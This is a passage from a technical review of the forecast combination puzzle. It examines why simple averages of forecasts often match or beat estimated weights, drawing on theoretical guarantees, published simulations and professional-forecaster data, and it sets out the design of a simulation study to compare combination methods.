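These penalties are large when the record is short. Suppose the best of five forecasters has a Brier score of 0.10 over twenty yes-or-no questions. The tighter bound guarantees a score of 0.261 or better, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by answering 50 per cent to every question. With a hundred questions, the bound guarantees 0.132, well below 0.25.

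Ballarin and colleagues also derive bounds that stop growing with $T$ when one forecaster's expected loss is lower than everyone else's by a gap $\Delta$. If losses are independent across outcomes, a version of Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has expected regret of at most $(5\log m+25)/\Delta$. With five forecasters and a gap of 0.05, that is about 661. Losses can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than about 661 outcomes. Based on simulations, Ballarin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative.

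The best forecaster is also a poor benchmark when a combination can beat every individual forecaster. In the two-forecast example, the better forecast has an MSE of 1, while the simple average has an MSE of 0.910. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* proposes adding the simple average as a candidate, so that the method is also measured against it. Adding a sixth candidate to the five institutions raises the maximum regret in the squared-error bound only from 3.2 to 3.6.

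### The price of aiming higher

Yang (2004), in *Combining Forecasting Procedures*, proved comparable results for expected squared error, under assumptions about the distribution of the next outcome. The combined forecast's expected squared error is at most a constant multiple of the best candidate's, plus a penalty. The constant matters when differences in accuracy are small. If it were 2 and the best candidate had an MSE of 1, the guarantee would allow the combined forecast an MSE of more than 2.

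Yang also studied the penalty for trying to match the best linear combination, and concluded that indiscriminate combining can greatly reduce accuracy because the best weights are so hard to estimate. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* states the rates at which the penalties shrink. For matching the best single forecast, the rate is $\log m/T$. For matching the best combination with non-negative weights that sum to one, it is

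$$\frac{m\log(1+T/m)}{T}\ \text{ if } T>m^2,\qquad \frac{\log m}{\sqrt{T\log T}}\ \text{ if } T\leq m^2 .$$

With 10,000 outcomes, going from five forecasts to fifty multiplies the rate by about 2.4 for the best single forecast and by about 7 for the best combination. These rates leave out constants, so the five-institution forecaster can't work out an actual penalty from them.

### Guarantees against everything the forecasters know

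The most ambitious benchmark is a forecast made with all the forecasters' information. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, measure how much a combination reduces the MSE compared with always forecasting the long-run mean, then divide that by the reduction possible with all the information. In their model, the forecasters make no errors and differ only in what they know.

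Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a ratio above zero. Suppose two people each see one coin, and the event is that the coins differ. Each must say 50 per cent, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases with a condition called *projective substitutes*. Suppose that one group of forecasters, A, predicts what another group, B, would conclude from its information. The condition requires that if both groups then learn what some further forecaster knows, the MSE of A's prediction must not rise. In the coin example, the second person (A) can predict the 50 per cent of the first (B) exactly. Once both know what the second coin shows, B knows the answer but A can still do no better than predict 50 per cent, so the MSE rises and the condition fails.

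Under this condition, the simple average of two forecasts achieves at least 70.6 per cent of the possible reduction in MSE, and no method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more. With five forecasters, the simple average achieves at least 33.6 per cent, and no such method can guarantee more than 36 per cent. Someone who also knows the long-run mean can guarantee 41.2 per cent by extremizing. For example, if inflation has a variance of 3 and combining all the forecasters' information would reduce the MSE to 1, the simple average of five forecasts has an MSE of at most 2.33.

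The proof uses the identity above for the simple average. Either the forecasts differ a lot, in which case averaging helps, or each forecaster already knows much of what there is to know. The guaranteed share falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$ as forecasters join, because the benchmark includes their information too. This doesn't mean that a larger group forecasts worse.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, instead study the largest possible difference in Brier score between a method and someone who knows everything the forecasters know. For two forecasters with no restriction on their information, always answering 50 per cent keeps this difference to at most 0.25, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. If the forecasters' information is independent given whether the event will happen, a formula based on log-odds keeps the difference below 0.0226,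 according to a numerical search for the worst case. No method can guarantee less than about 0.0225. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.25 comes from assuming independence.

### How much data would the ideal method need?

These worst-case guarantees don't use past outcomes. With enough of them, one could learn the ideal aggregator, which gives the true probability of the event for every possible set of forecasts. Chen and Lin (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, ask how many that takes. Suppose each of $m$ forecasters can receive $r$ different signals, and we want a mean squared distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from the ideal aggregator, with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, some situations require at least

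$$\frac{r^{\,m-2}}{\varepsilon}$$

past outcomes, and $r^m/\varepsilon^2$ are always enough. With four possible signals, each additional forecaster multiplies the minimum by four. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives 6,400 for five forecasters and about 6.6 million for ten. The constants are missing, so only the growth is informative.

Chen and Lin trace the difficulty to the correlations between the forecasters' signals. If the signals are independent given the outcome, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ past outcomes are enough for any number of forecasters. They suggest that the difficulty partly explains the combination puzzle, and note that several well-known studies had between 24 and 100 outcomes available for learning. But their minimum applies to the hardest situations, and a forecaster who wants only a good combination may need far fewer outcomes.

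### Why the guarantees rarely pick a winner

In the two-forecast example, the convexity guarantee shows only that the simple average's MSE is at most 1.22, the average of the two forecasts' error variances. It doesn't establish whether the simple average has a lower MSE than estimated or shrunken weights, because it puts no lower limit on their MSE. The regret bounds don't apply, because normally distributed errors have no maximum.

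Exact formulas for how much estimating the weights adds to forecast error can be used to rank the methods, but they require variances and covariances that the forecaster doesn't know. James–Stein dominance comes closest to avoiding this problem, because it means that shrunken weights are better than least-squares weights whatever the covariances are. However, it requires normal errors, a stable process and at least four forecasts, and it doesn't establish whether the simple average would have been better than both.

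## What do simulations and real forecasts show so far?

Bates and Granger noticed in their 1969 paper that simple averages could do better than estimated optimal weights. In 1989, Robert Clemen reviewed the literature and asked why the simple average works so well and when other methods do better. James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" in a 2004 study that used many small models to forecast output growth in seven developed countries. The simple average and other methods that adapt little to past data were among the most accurate ways of combining the models.

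Later evidence is more mixed. In 2013 Genre and colleagues combined professional forecasters' predictions of three economic variables. Some complex methods looked promising, but their advantage over the simple average became unclear when the evaluation period included a financial crisis. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, which reviews these studies, also cites the M4 forecasting competition as evidence that some combining methods can beat the simple average.

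The usual explanation is error in estimating the weights. Simulations can test this directly, because the researcher knows the optimal weights and can measure how much accuracy the combined forecast loses when the weights are estimated.

### Two forecasts and thirty observations

Claeskens and colleagues followed a design by Smith and Wallis in which each value of a series depends on the two before it:

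$$z_t=\phi_1z_{t-1}+\phi_2z_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t .$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are normal with variance 1. One forecast uses only the latest value of the series, and the other uses only the value before that. Each simulated record has 30 observations, which provide 28 pairs of past errors for estimating the weights. Claeskens and colleagues gave both forecasting models their true coefficients, so that only the weights contained estimation error. They repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. The table shows the error variance of the combined forecast in four of their settings.

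| $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ | Simple average | Inverse-variance weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.1 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When $\phi_1=\phi_2$, the two forecasts have the same error variance, so equal weights are optimal and estimating the weights can only make the combined forecast less accurate. In 13 settings of this kind, estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by 3.5 to 4 per cent. The exact formula for independent normal errors, with estimated means, gives an increase of 4 per cent for 28 outcomes. The average error was always within 0.0004 of zero, so the squared bias was negligible and practically all of the loss of accuracy came from variance.

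With $\phi_1=0.5$ and $\phi_2=-0.9$, estimated optimal weights reduced the error variance by 16 per cent compared with the simple average. Most of this gain came from giving little weight to the poorer forecast. The two forecasts had error variances of about 5.26 and 2.32, so using the better one alone would have done nearly as well as the estimated combination.

Claeskens and colleagues ran 13 settings with $\phi_1=0.5$. Estimated optimal weights clearly beat the simple average in five of them and tied with it in one. Inverse-variance weights were never more than 0.5 per cent worse than the simple average and were up to 14 per cent better, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore covariances when the record is short.

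### Several forecasts and a hundred outcomes

Elliott and Liao simulated larger groups of forecasters and used 100 past outcomes to estimate the weights. The forecasters' noise and the unpredictable shock both had variance 1. They repeated the estimation 10,000 times and tested each set of weights on 1,000 new outcomes.

In their first design, the worst case for the simple average, the optimal combination averages only the useful forecasts. The table shows the MSE with eight forecasts.

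| Useful forecasts | Optimal weights, if known | Estimated weights | Simple average | Subset averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 1.293 | 1.304 | 1.263 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |

Estimating the weights adds nearly 8 per cent to the minimum MSE in every row, as the exact formula predicts for eight forecasts and 100 outcomes. The simple average has an MSE 1 per cent above the minimum with seven useful forecasts, but 16 per cent above it with two. Subset averaging does very well with two useful forecasts, but Elliott and Liao devised it for this case.

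Elliott and Liao also drew the correlations between forecasters at random. When they kept only cases in which no optimal weight was negative, the simple average did best. With eight forecasts, its MSE was 1.407, compared with 1.490 for estimated weights and 1.448 for subset averaging. When they also allowed negative optimal weights, estimated weights beat the simple average in every setting they report. With seven forecasts, for example, the MSE was 1.398 for estimated weights and 1.469 for the simple average.

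In these simulations, the puzzle appears or disappears depending on whether optimal weights can be negative. Elliott and Liao's survey data support two of their other assumptions, that forecasters have similar error variances and positively correlated errors. Neither assumption rules out negative optimal weights, which Elliott and Liao exclude with a separate restriction.

The length of the record matters too. In the example with seven forecasts, the exact formula implies that estimated weights need about 58 outcomes to match the simple average. With 20 outcomes, their MSE would be 1.92.

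### Outcomes that are hard to predict

*Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) gives a reason why optimal weights might improve little over equal weights even when the two are far apart. A larger shared shock leaves the optimal weights unchanged but shrinks the percentage by which they reduce the MSE.

Elliott simulated three forecasts whose optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. Each record has 80 outcomes. The first 40 provide the initial weights, which are then updated after every new outcome. The last column of the table shows how often a statistical test on the full record rejects the hypothesis that the optimal weights are equal.

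| Standard deviation of the shock | Simple average's MSE relative to estimated weights | Test rejects equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | +7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | +1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | −2.5% | 18% |

When the shock has a standard deviation of 4, the simple average is slightly more accurate than a combination with estimated weights, yet the test rejects equal weights in more than a third of samples. The rejections are correct because the optimal weights are unequal, but a forecaster who responded by switching to estimated weights would not gain accuracy.

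Elliott then combined three simple statistical forecasts for each of seven US economic series at horizons of one, two and four quarters. Outcomes further ahead are usually harder to predict, so the advantage of optimal weights should shrink as the horizon lengthens, and it did for several series. For unemployment, the simple average had an MSE 14 per cent higher than estimated weights did at one quarter, but only 3 per cent higher at four quarters.

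In 14 of the 21 comparisons, however, the simple average had the lower MSE. At four quarters its MSE was 13 per cent lower for GDP and 26 per cent lower for consumption. Unpredictable shocks can reduce the gain from optimal weights towards zero, but they can't make it negative. Estimation error can make it negative. But if the errors were independent and their covariances stable, it would produce a 13 per cent gap with three forecasts only if the weights were estimated from about 17 outcomes or fewer, and Elliott had decades of quarterly data.

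Something else probably contributed to the two large gaps. Errors in year-ahead forecasts overlap from quarter to quarter, so the record contains less information than the same number of independent errors would. American growth also became less volatile during the period, which may have changed the best weights. The gaps may also be due to chance, since neither is statistically significant.

### Professional forecasters

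The Survey of Professional Forecasters allows a more direct test because it collects real forecasts of the American economy. Elliott and Liao found 6,648 groups of three participants who had forecast GDP growth for more than 40 of the same quarters. The simple average beat estimated weights in about half of the groups on outcomes that were not used to estimate the weights. The groups overlap heavily, as they did in Elliott's earlier test on groups of three.

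In Elliott and Liao's simulations with random correlations and no negative optimal weights, the simple average won in 50 to 54 per cent of trials, even though the covariances never changed. Estimation error alone would therefore produce a success rate of roughly one half.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* uses the same survey to compare methods on larger groups, with 13 or 14 forecasters before 1990 and 19 after 2000. One of the methods is Yang's AFTER. Like Hedge, it reduces a forecaster's weight exponentially as past errors accumulate, and it is designed to match the best individual forecaster. Multi-level AFTER applies the same procedure to the simple average, the regression and AFTER itself. The table shows each method's MSE divided by that of the simple average, averaged over horizons of one to four quarters.

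| Period and variable | Regression | Inverse-variance weights | AFTER | Multi-level AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990, inflation | 1.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Before 1990, GDP growth | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Before 1990, unemployment | 1.79 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| After 2000, inflation | 5.70 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| After 2000, GDP growth | 6.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| After 2000, unemployment | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

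Each row compares the methods on the same forecasters, outcomes and changes in the economy. Regression requires the most estimation and does worst in all six rows. After 2000, its first weights for 19 forecasters came from only 20 outcomes. Inverse-variance weights, which need just one variance per forecaster, match or beat the simple average every time. This pattern is hard to explain without estimation error.

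AFTER ranges from 10 per cent better than the simple average to 15 per cent worse, but it doesn't estimate covariances, so errors in estimating them can't explain that range. A forecaster's past accuracy seems to have been a useful guide for some variables but misleading for others.

Many participants skipped some quarters, so the comparison uses a data set in which other researchers had filled the gaps. Filling them differently changed the regression's ratio for GDP growth after 2000 from 6.55 to 3.03, so the exact size of its failure means little. No other method's ratio changed by more than 0.05. Multi-level AFTER was never more than 3 per cent worse than the simple average with either version of the data, and was up to 10 per cent better.

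### Causes other than estimation error

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* argues that researchers sometimes choose a combination method with the wrong aim. The aim can be to match the best individual forecast when nobody knows which one it is, or to produce a forecast better than any of them.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent predictors and some noise, each with variance 1. One forecaster knows the first predictor and the other knows the second. Each forecast has an MSE of 2, and their simple average has an MSE of 1.5. Their sum has an MSE of 1, because each forecast contains information that the other lacks. A method designed to match the better forecaster has an MSE of at least 2, so it does worse than the simple average however long the record is.

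In the paper's simulation of a similar case with 100 observations, AFTER did worse than the simple average, as expected. Regression did better when the predictors explained much of the outcome, but worse when they explained little and its weights were hard to estimate. In a second simulation, one of the two forecasts came from the true model, so combining could add little. AFTER matched or beat the simple average there, and regression did worse than AFTER throughout.

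These results show that a mismatch between method and purpose can produce the puzzle. They are less helpful to someone choosing a method, who may not be able to tell from a short record which situation applies. The paper proposes multi-level AFTER as a way round this difficulty.

Changes in the process being forecast are another possible cause. The paper's simulation combined six forecasting models on series of 150 observations whose behaviour changes after the 50th and 100th. The table shows each method's MSE relative to the simple average.

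| Outcomes used for the weights | Regression | Inverse-variance weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past outcomes | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

When they use the full record, all three methods do worse than the simple average. Dropping old outcomes helps inverse-variance weights and AFTER but greatly increases the regression's estimation error. But the design is rather extreme. For the first 50 observations, each value depends on the previous four through coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 1. Their sum exceeds 1 about 96 per cent of the time, which makes the series grow explosively. The results may not carry over to more stable series such as inflation.

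Researchers also tend to discard poor forecasts before they combine the rest, which favours the simple average. In the example with two predictors, adding a third forecast that contains no information raises the simple average's MSE from 1.5 to 1.89, while the MSE of a method that learns to give it no weight rises only slightly.

To study screening, the paper built 20 models of an outcome that depends on seven of 20 possible predictors, then kept between 10 and 80 per cent of the models. In the setting with low noise and uncorrelated predictors, AFTER's MSE was 5.5 per cent below the simple average's when 80 per cent of the models were kept, but only 0.2 per cent below it when 10 per cent were kept. Screening thus removed nearly all of AFTER's advantage, but it helped regression, whose MSE fell from 15 to 2 per cent above the simple average's because there were fewer weights to estimate.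 Screening can therefore explain why the simple average is hard to beat, but not why regression does worse than the simple average.

### Two studies from 2026

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* combined 13 forecasts of the US equity premium (the return on shares minus the return on Treasury bills). In the test period, January 2007 to August 2019, both equal weights and estimated optimal weights predicted the next month's premium less accurately than its historical average. A mixture of the two, with a shrinkage factor chosen from the data, beat the historical average under every division of the sample and reduced the MSE by up to 5.4 per cent. With data extended to December 2024, the mixture still did best at the one-month horizon, but the gains were smaller.

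At horizons of one and two years, optimal weights based on recent data performed best. This does not necessarily contradict Elliott's prediction that averaging should do relatively better at long horizons, because the argument depends on long horizons being harder to predict, and in this sample they were easier. One method reduced the MSE by 57 per cent at two years but did not reduce it at one month. The two-year results are tentative because the test period contains only about six separate two-year spans.

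The chosen shrinkage factor was often close to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. In one configuration, it exceeded 0.9 for 66 per cent of the one-month forecasts. The study presents this as evidence that real error covariances often come close to making equal weights optimal. But in that configuration, the initial "optimal" weights for 13 forecasts came from six months of data, too few to determine them uniquely, so heavy shrinkage would be sensible whatever the covariances were.

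Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, trained a neural network to combine exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two standard families of models that forecast a series from its own past. They trained it on simulated series, each a weighted average of one process from each family, with the same random shocks driving both processes. The network learned to forecast directly from at most 64 past values, without first fitting the two models and then estimating weights.

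The network was competitive with equal-weight combinations on real data and sometimes beat them, but Montero-Manso and Scharth describe the gains as modest. This suggests that better estimation can bring only limited improvement. Their simulations favour equal weights in one respect, because they drew the true weight uniformly from 0 to 1, so it averages one half. A simulation centred on 0.8 would have been a harder test.

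### Do accuracy tests favour the simple average?

Frazier and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes partly from how researchers compare methods. Researchers usually test the hypothesis that the simple average is at least as accurate as the estimated combination, and reject it only if the simple average's extra loss on new outcomes is large compared with its standard error.

The test assumes that the average difference in loss, multiplied by the square root of the number of test outcomes, is approximately normal. But the MSE is so flat near its minimum that this product goes to zero when the two sets of weights are close. A test designed to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time then gives almost none, and it also misses real differences.

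To measure this, Frazier and colleagues ran a simulation in which equal weights are only slightly worse than optimal. It uses the same kind of series and forecasts as Claeskens and colleagues' simulation and again reserves half of each sample for testing. The table shows how often the usual test and a version with critical values suited to combined forecasts detected the difference.

| Total observations | Usual test | Corrected test |
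|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 30.4% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 65.5% |

The usual test has almost no power here, but the differences it fails to detect have very little practical importance. With the coefficients that Frazier and colleagues used, the MSE of equal weights is only about 0.2 per cent above the minimum. Estimating the weight from 500 observations also raises the MSE by about 0.2 per cent, so with 1,000 observations in total the two methods are equally accurate. Even with 5,000, switching to estimated weights would reduce the MSE by only about 0.15 per cent.

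Low power can explain why studies often find no significant difference between the simple average and estimated weights, but not why the simple average so often has the lower measured error, because a test's power doesn't affect the errors being compared. For example, low power can't account for the regression's MSE for inflation after 2000, which was more than five times that of the simple average.

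Frazier and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the forecasting models and the weights together instead of in two steps. They prove that this gives more accurate combinations than the two-step method in large samples. In their simulated example, joint estimation amounts to fitting a single model that uses both past values, as the process that generated the data does. With the coefficients used for the table, this lowers the best achievable MSE from 1.14 to 1 by improving the forecasts themselves rather than the weights placed on them.

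They also tested the remedy on forecasts of the distribution of daily S&P 500 returns. The average log score, where higher is better, was 3.348 for equal weights, 3.346 for weights estimated in a second step and 3.360 for joint estimation. Joint estimation was significantly better than both alternatives, but it requires access to the models, which the inflation forecaster doesn't have.

### Weighing the explanations

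Estimation error and small potential gains are parts of one explanation, because the simple average does better only when estimating the weights adds more forecast error than the optimal weights would remove. Low test power has a similar cause, since small gains are also hard to detect.

The word "puzzle" also covers results of very different sizes. Smith and Wallis concluded that in an example from Stock and Watson's work, the puzzle was based on a gain that "has no practical significance". With two or three forecasts and a few dozen outcomes, the simple average and estimated weights are often within a few per cent of each other in accuracy. With 19 forecasters and 20 outcomes, unrestricted regression can fail badly. Estimation error is enough to explain both results.

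When a method loses by more than estimation error would predict, as in Elliott's year-ahead forecasts, the most plausible additional cause is that the best weights changed over time. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because these studies of real forecasts don't separate such changes from overlapping errors or bad luck.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also suggests publication bias as an explanation, since it is more surprising when a simple method beats a sophisticated one. Selective reporting can't explain Elliott and Liao's survey result, which counts every eligible group of three forecasters. It may have influenced which other comparisons were published, but none of these studies measures this effect.

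## What simulation evidence would be needed to choose a method?

No study yet covers a forecaster with five institutions and twenty past outcomes. Claeskens and colleagues simulated two forecasts with about thirty outcomes, while Elliott and Liao simulated larger groups with a hundred outcomes and compared different methods. Tests on real forecasts would avoid artificial data, but real records are usually too short to distinguish methods whose MSEs differ by a few per cent.

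### How many real outcomes would it take?

If the optimal weights in the two-forecast example were already known, they would give an MSE of 0.871, compared with 0.910 for the simple average. How many outcomes would a test need to detect that difference?

Let $e_o$ be the error of the optimal combination and $e_a$ the error of the simple average. They differ by a multiple of the gap between the two forecasts, so $e_a=e_o+\delta$. As before, $e_o$ is independent of that gap when the errors are normal. The variance of $\delta$ is therefore the difference between the two MSEs, $s^2=0.039$. On a single outcome, the simple average's extra squared error is

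$$d=e_a^2-e_o^2=2e_o\delta+\delta^2,$$

which has mean $s^2$ and variance $4V^*s^2+2s^4$. Its standard deviation is 0.373, nearly ten times its mean.

For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the mean of $d$ must be about $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors above zero. With $N$ independent outcomes, that requires

$$N=2.80^2\,\frac{4V^*s^2+2s^4}{s^4}\approx7.85\left(\frac4g+2\right),$$

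where $g=s^2/V^*$ is again the proportion by which the simple average's MSE exceeds the minimum. In the example $g$ is 4.5 per cent and $N$ is about 716, or 179 years of quarterly data.

| Simple average's excess MSE, $g$ | Outcomes for estimated weights to break even | Outcomes to detect the optimal weights' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 24 | 716 |
| 10% | 12 | 330 |
| 25% | 6 | 141 |
| 100% | 3 | 47 |

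The break-even figures are averages over all the records that might have occurred, but a test on real data has only one sequence of outcomes. With twenty test outcomes, the simple average would have a lower measured MSE than even the true optimal weights about 32 per cent of the time. Real data can therefore show fairly quickly that a method is very bad, but not that it is slightly inferior.

Elliott and Liao used Survey of Professional Forecasters data from late 1968 to the end of 2019, a span of 205 quarters. If two forecasters like those in the example had answered every quarter, with independent errors, the test would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Estimated weights have a smaller advantage than optimal ones, and Frazier and colleagues found that estimating the weights can further reduce the usual test's power.

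Pooling several variables helps less when $d$ is correlated across them. Thirty-five series with twenty outcomes each supply 700 outcomes, but if the correlation of $d$ between any two series in the same period is 0.1, those outcomes contain only as much information as about 160 independent ones.

Probability forecasts have the same problem. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a forecaster who always gives the true probability and others who add noise to its log-odds. One of the noisy forecasters was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, but still had a better log score than the perfect forecaster in about 24 per cent of 50-question tournaments. For the Brier score, a calculation like the one above shows that detecting a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off takes about 520 independent questions if the true probabilities are spread evenly between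 0 and 1.

Questions in real tournaments are often related. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* gives the example of asking whether mpox will reach each of 15 countries. It proposes weighting each question in a group of $N$ logically related questions by $\log_2(N+1)/(N+1)$, so that six related questions together count as 2.4 questions. In a 2024 tournament for AI forecasters, weights of this kind moved one entrant from 18th place to 36th, even though it had answered more than a hundred questions.

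### Aims and data-generating mechanisms

In a simulation, the researcher knows the process that generates the outcomes and can generate as many as needed. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend planning a simulation study under five headings, abbreviated ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures.

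The simulations should show which methods a forecaster should rule out for a given number of forecasts and past outcomes, and how the others compare when the error covariances are unknown. They therefore need to vary both the quantities the forecaster knows and those the forecaster doesn't. In the grid below, the best forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
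| Past outcomes, $T$ | 10, 20, 50, 100, 500 |
| Forecasts, $m$ | 2, 5, 10, 20 |
| Correlation between errors | 0, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Highest error variance divided by lowest | 1, 1.44, 4 |
| Distribution of errors | normal, or Student's $t$ with 5 degrees of freedom |
| Bias | none, or every second forecast 0.5 too low |
| Best weights | constant, or reversed halfway through the record |

The simulations need to cover a wide range of $T$ because rankings by MSE can reverse as the sample grows. Morris and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a method with a constant bias to an unbiased but less precise one. The biased method has the lower MSE below 60 observations and the higher MSE above 60. The values of $m$ determine how many weights must be estimated.

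A correlation of zero suits inverse-variance weights, while 0.9 is closer to the high correlations among professional forecasters. When the variances are equal, the simple average is optimal. For two forecasts with a variance ratio of 4, the poorer one's optimal weight is zero at a correlation of 0.5 and negative at 0.9. The grid therefore includes cases where the optimal weights satisfy the restriction that determined which method performed best in Elliott and Liao's simulations, and cases where they violate it. With more than two forecasts, the variances can be evenly spaced between the lowest and the highest.

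The $t$ distribution, rescaled to the same variance, allows occasional very large errors. Drawing all the forecasters' errors from one multivariate $t$ distribution makes the very large ones tend to occur together, as they would in a financial crisis.

Bias matters because correcting it also adds error. In the two-forecast example, a bias of 0.5 in one forecast makes the simple average 0.25 too low and adds 0.0625 to its MSE. Subtracting the average past error removes the bias but adds $0.91/T$ to the MSE, so the correction lowers the MSE only after about 15 outcomes.

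The simulation of a change in weights swaps the forecasters' error variances halfway through the record, so that the most accurate forecaster becomes the least accurate. In the two-forecast example, weights based on the whole record then tend to one half, however long the record is. Weights based on the second half alone can beat the simple average, but only if the full record has at least 49 outcomes and the person combining the forecasts knows when the change happened.

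Morris and colleagues prefer varying all the factors together to changing one at a time, because the effect of one factor may depend on another. The full grid has 1,440 scenarios, and 720 of them reverse the variances. In 240 of those 720, the variances are equal, so the reversal changes nothing. Removing these duplicates leaves 1,200 scenarios.

The next table gives the exact increase in MSE from estimating weights that sum to one, when the errors are normal, unbiased and stable. It also marks the cells where the record is too short to estimate free weights.

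| Forecasts | $T=10$ | $T=20$ | $T=50$ | $T=100$ | $T=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 27% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | too short | 90% | 22.5% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 20 | too short | too short | 63% | 24% | 4.0% |

In the three marked cells, a regression with free weights and a constant has more coefficients than outcomes. The regression can also forecast poorly in unmarked cells. With ten forecasts and twenty outcomes, for example, its MSE is 136 per cent above the best that such a regression could achieve.

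The table can also be used to test the code. Morris and colleagues advise including methods with known properties, and a program that doesn't reproduce these percentages contains a mistake.

### Estimands, methods and performance measures

The study should judge a combined forecast mainly by its expected squared error on the next outcome, since that outcome is what the forecast tries to predict. This target is unusual in simulation studies. Morris and colleagues sampled 100 such studies from a 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* and found only three that were mainly about prediction. The optimal weights can serve as a secondary estimand (a quantity that a method tries to estimate), since the researcher can calculate them from the known covariances.

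The methods must not use those covariances. In the earlier shrinkage example, the best factor with twenty outcomes was 0.55, but finding it required the true variances and correlation. In a fair test, the method has to calculate its factor from the twenty outcomes.

The comparison should include:

- the simple average and the median
- inverse-variance weights
- estimated weights that sum to one, with and without a ban on negative weights
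- free weights with a constant
- weights shrunk towards equality by a data-driven factor
- subset averaging
- AFTER and multi-level AFTER
- the forecaster with the best past record

Each method that uses past errors also needs a version that uses only recent outcomes, because the best weights change partway through 480 of the 1,200 scenarios. The known optimal weights provide a benchmark that no method can be expected to reach.

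The study also needs a rule for what to do when a method fails. Morris and colleagues point out that an analyst whose model fails would try something else, so a study can evaluate the whole procedure, including the fallback. Here, the study could use the simple average whenever a regression can't be fitted, and it would report how often that happened.

The main measure is the method's MSE divided by the simple average's, with bias and variance reported separately to explain it. This ratio does not show how often a method does worse than the simple average, or by how much. In the two-forecast example with twenty outcomes and normal errors, estimated weights beat the simple average in about 64 per cent of records, but their average MSE is 1 per cent higher because their losses tend to be larger than their gains. In about 10 per cent of records, their expected squared error is at least 10 per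 cent above the simple average's. The study should report how often this happens in every scenario, along with each method's worst scenario for a given $T$ and $m$.

### How many repetitions?

A simulated MSE is itself an estimate, and its Monte Carlo standard error measures how much it would vary if someone reran the simulation with different random numbers. If repetition $r$ gives a loss of $L_r$ and the average over $R$ repetitions is $\bar L$, the standard error is

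$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_r(L_r-\bar L)^2}{R(R-1)}} .$$

Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies, 93 of which didn't mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that reported the number of repetitions, only four gave any reason for it.

For a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma^2$. Estimating the MSE with a standard error of 0.2 per cent of its value therefore takes $(\sqrt2/0.002)^2=500{,}000$ independent draws. For errors with a $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, it takes two million. With four degrees of freedom, the squared error has infinite variance, so no number of draws would achieve this standard error.

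Comparing two methods on separate draws takes about a million draws per method, because the noise in both MSEs enters the difference. Morris and colleagues recommend applying every method to the same simulated data, so that much of the noise cancels. In the two-forecast example with $T=20$, about 97,000 paired draws are then enough to estimate the difference in MSE between estimated and equal weights with the same precision.

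Without pairing, simulation error can look like a difference between methods. Claeskens and colleagues simulated a million outcomes for estimated weights but calculated the simple average's error variance exactly. In one setting, inverse-variance weights seemed to raise the error variance by 0.0035, but in their breakdown they attribute 0.0034 of that to simulation error.

The simulation often does not need to draw the next outcome. Once a simulated record has produced weights $\hat w$, the known covariance matrix gives their expected squared error as $\hat w'\Sigma\hat w$, plus any squared bias. The remaining simulation error comes only from variation between records, and about 1,650 records are enough in the example.

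This shortcut requires the weights to sum to one and the next errors to be independent of the record. If the best weights change, $\Sigma$ must be the covariance matrix after the change. Weights that are not constrained to sum to one need a longer formula that includes the outcome's mean and variance. The median and other methods that depend on the current forecasts still require paired draws.

Other cells need more records. With five forecasts and ten outcomes, estimated weights are occasionally so inaccurate that about 74,000 records are needed for a standard error of 0.2 per cent. Simulating 100,000 records per scenario would therefore be enough for weights that sum to one in every unmarked cell with normal errors. This would require 120 million records in total and give a standard error of at most 0.16 percentage points for the frequency of large losses. Heavy tails and free weights may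 need more records, which would be visible in the Monte Carlo standard errors.

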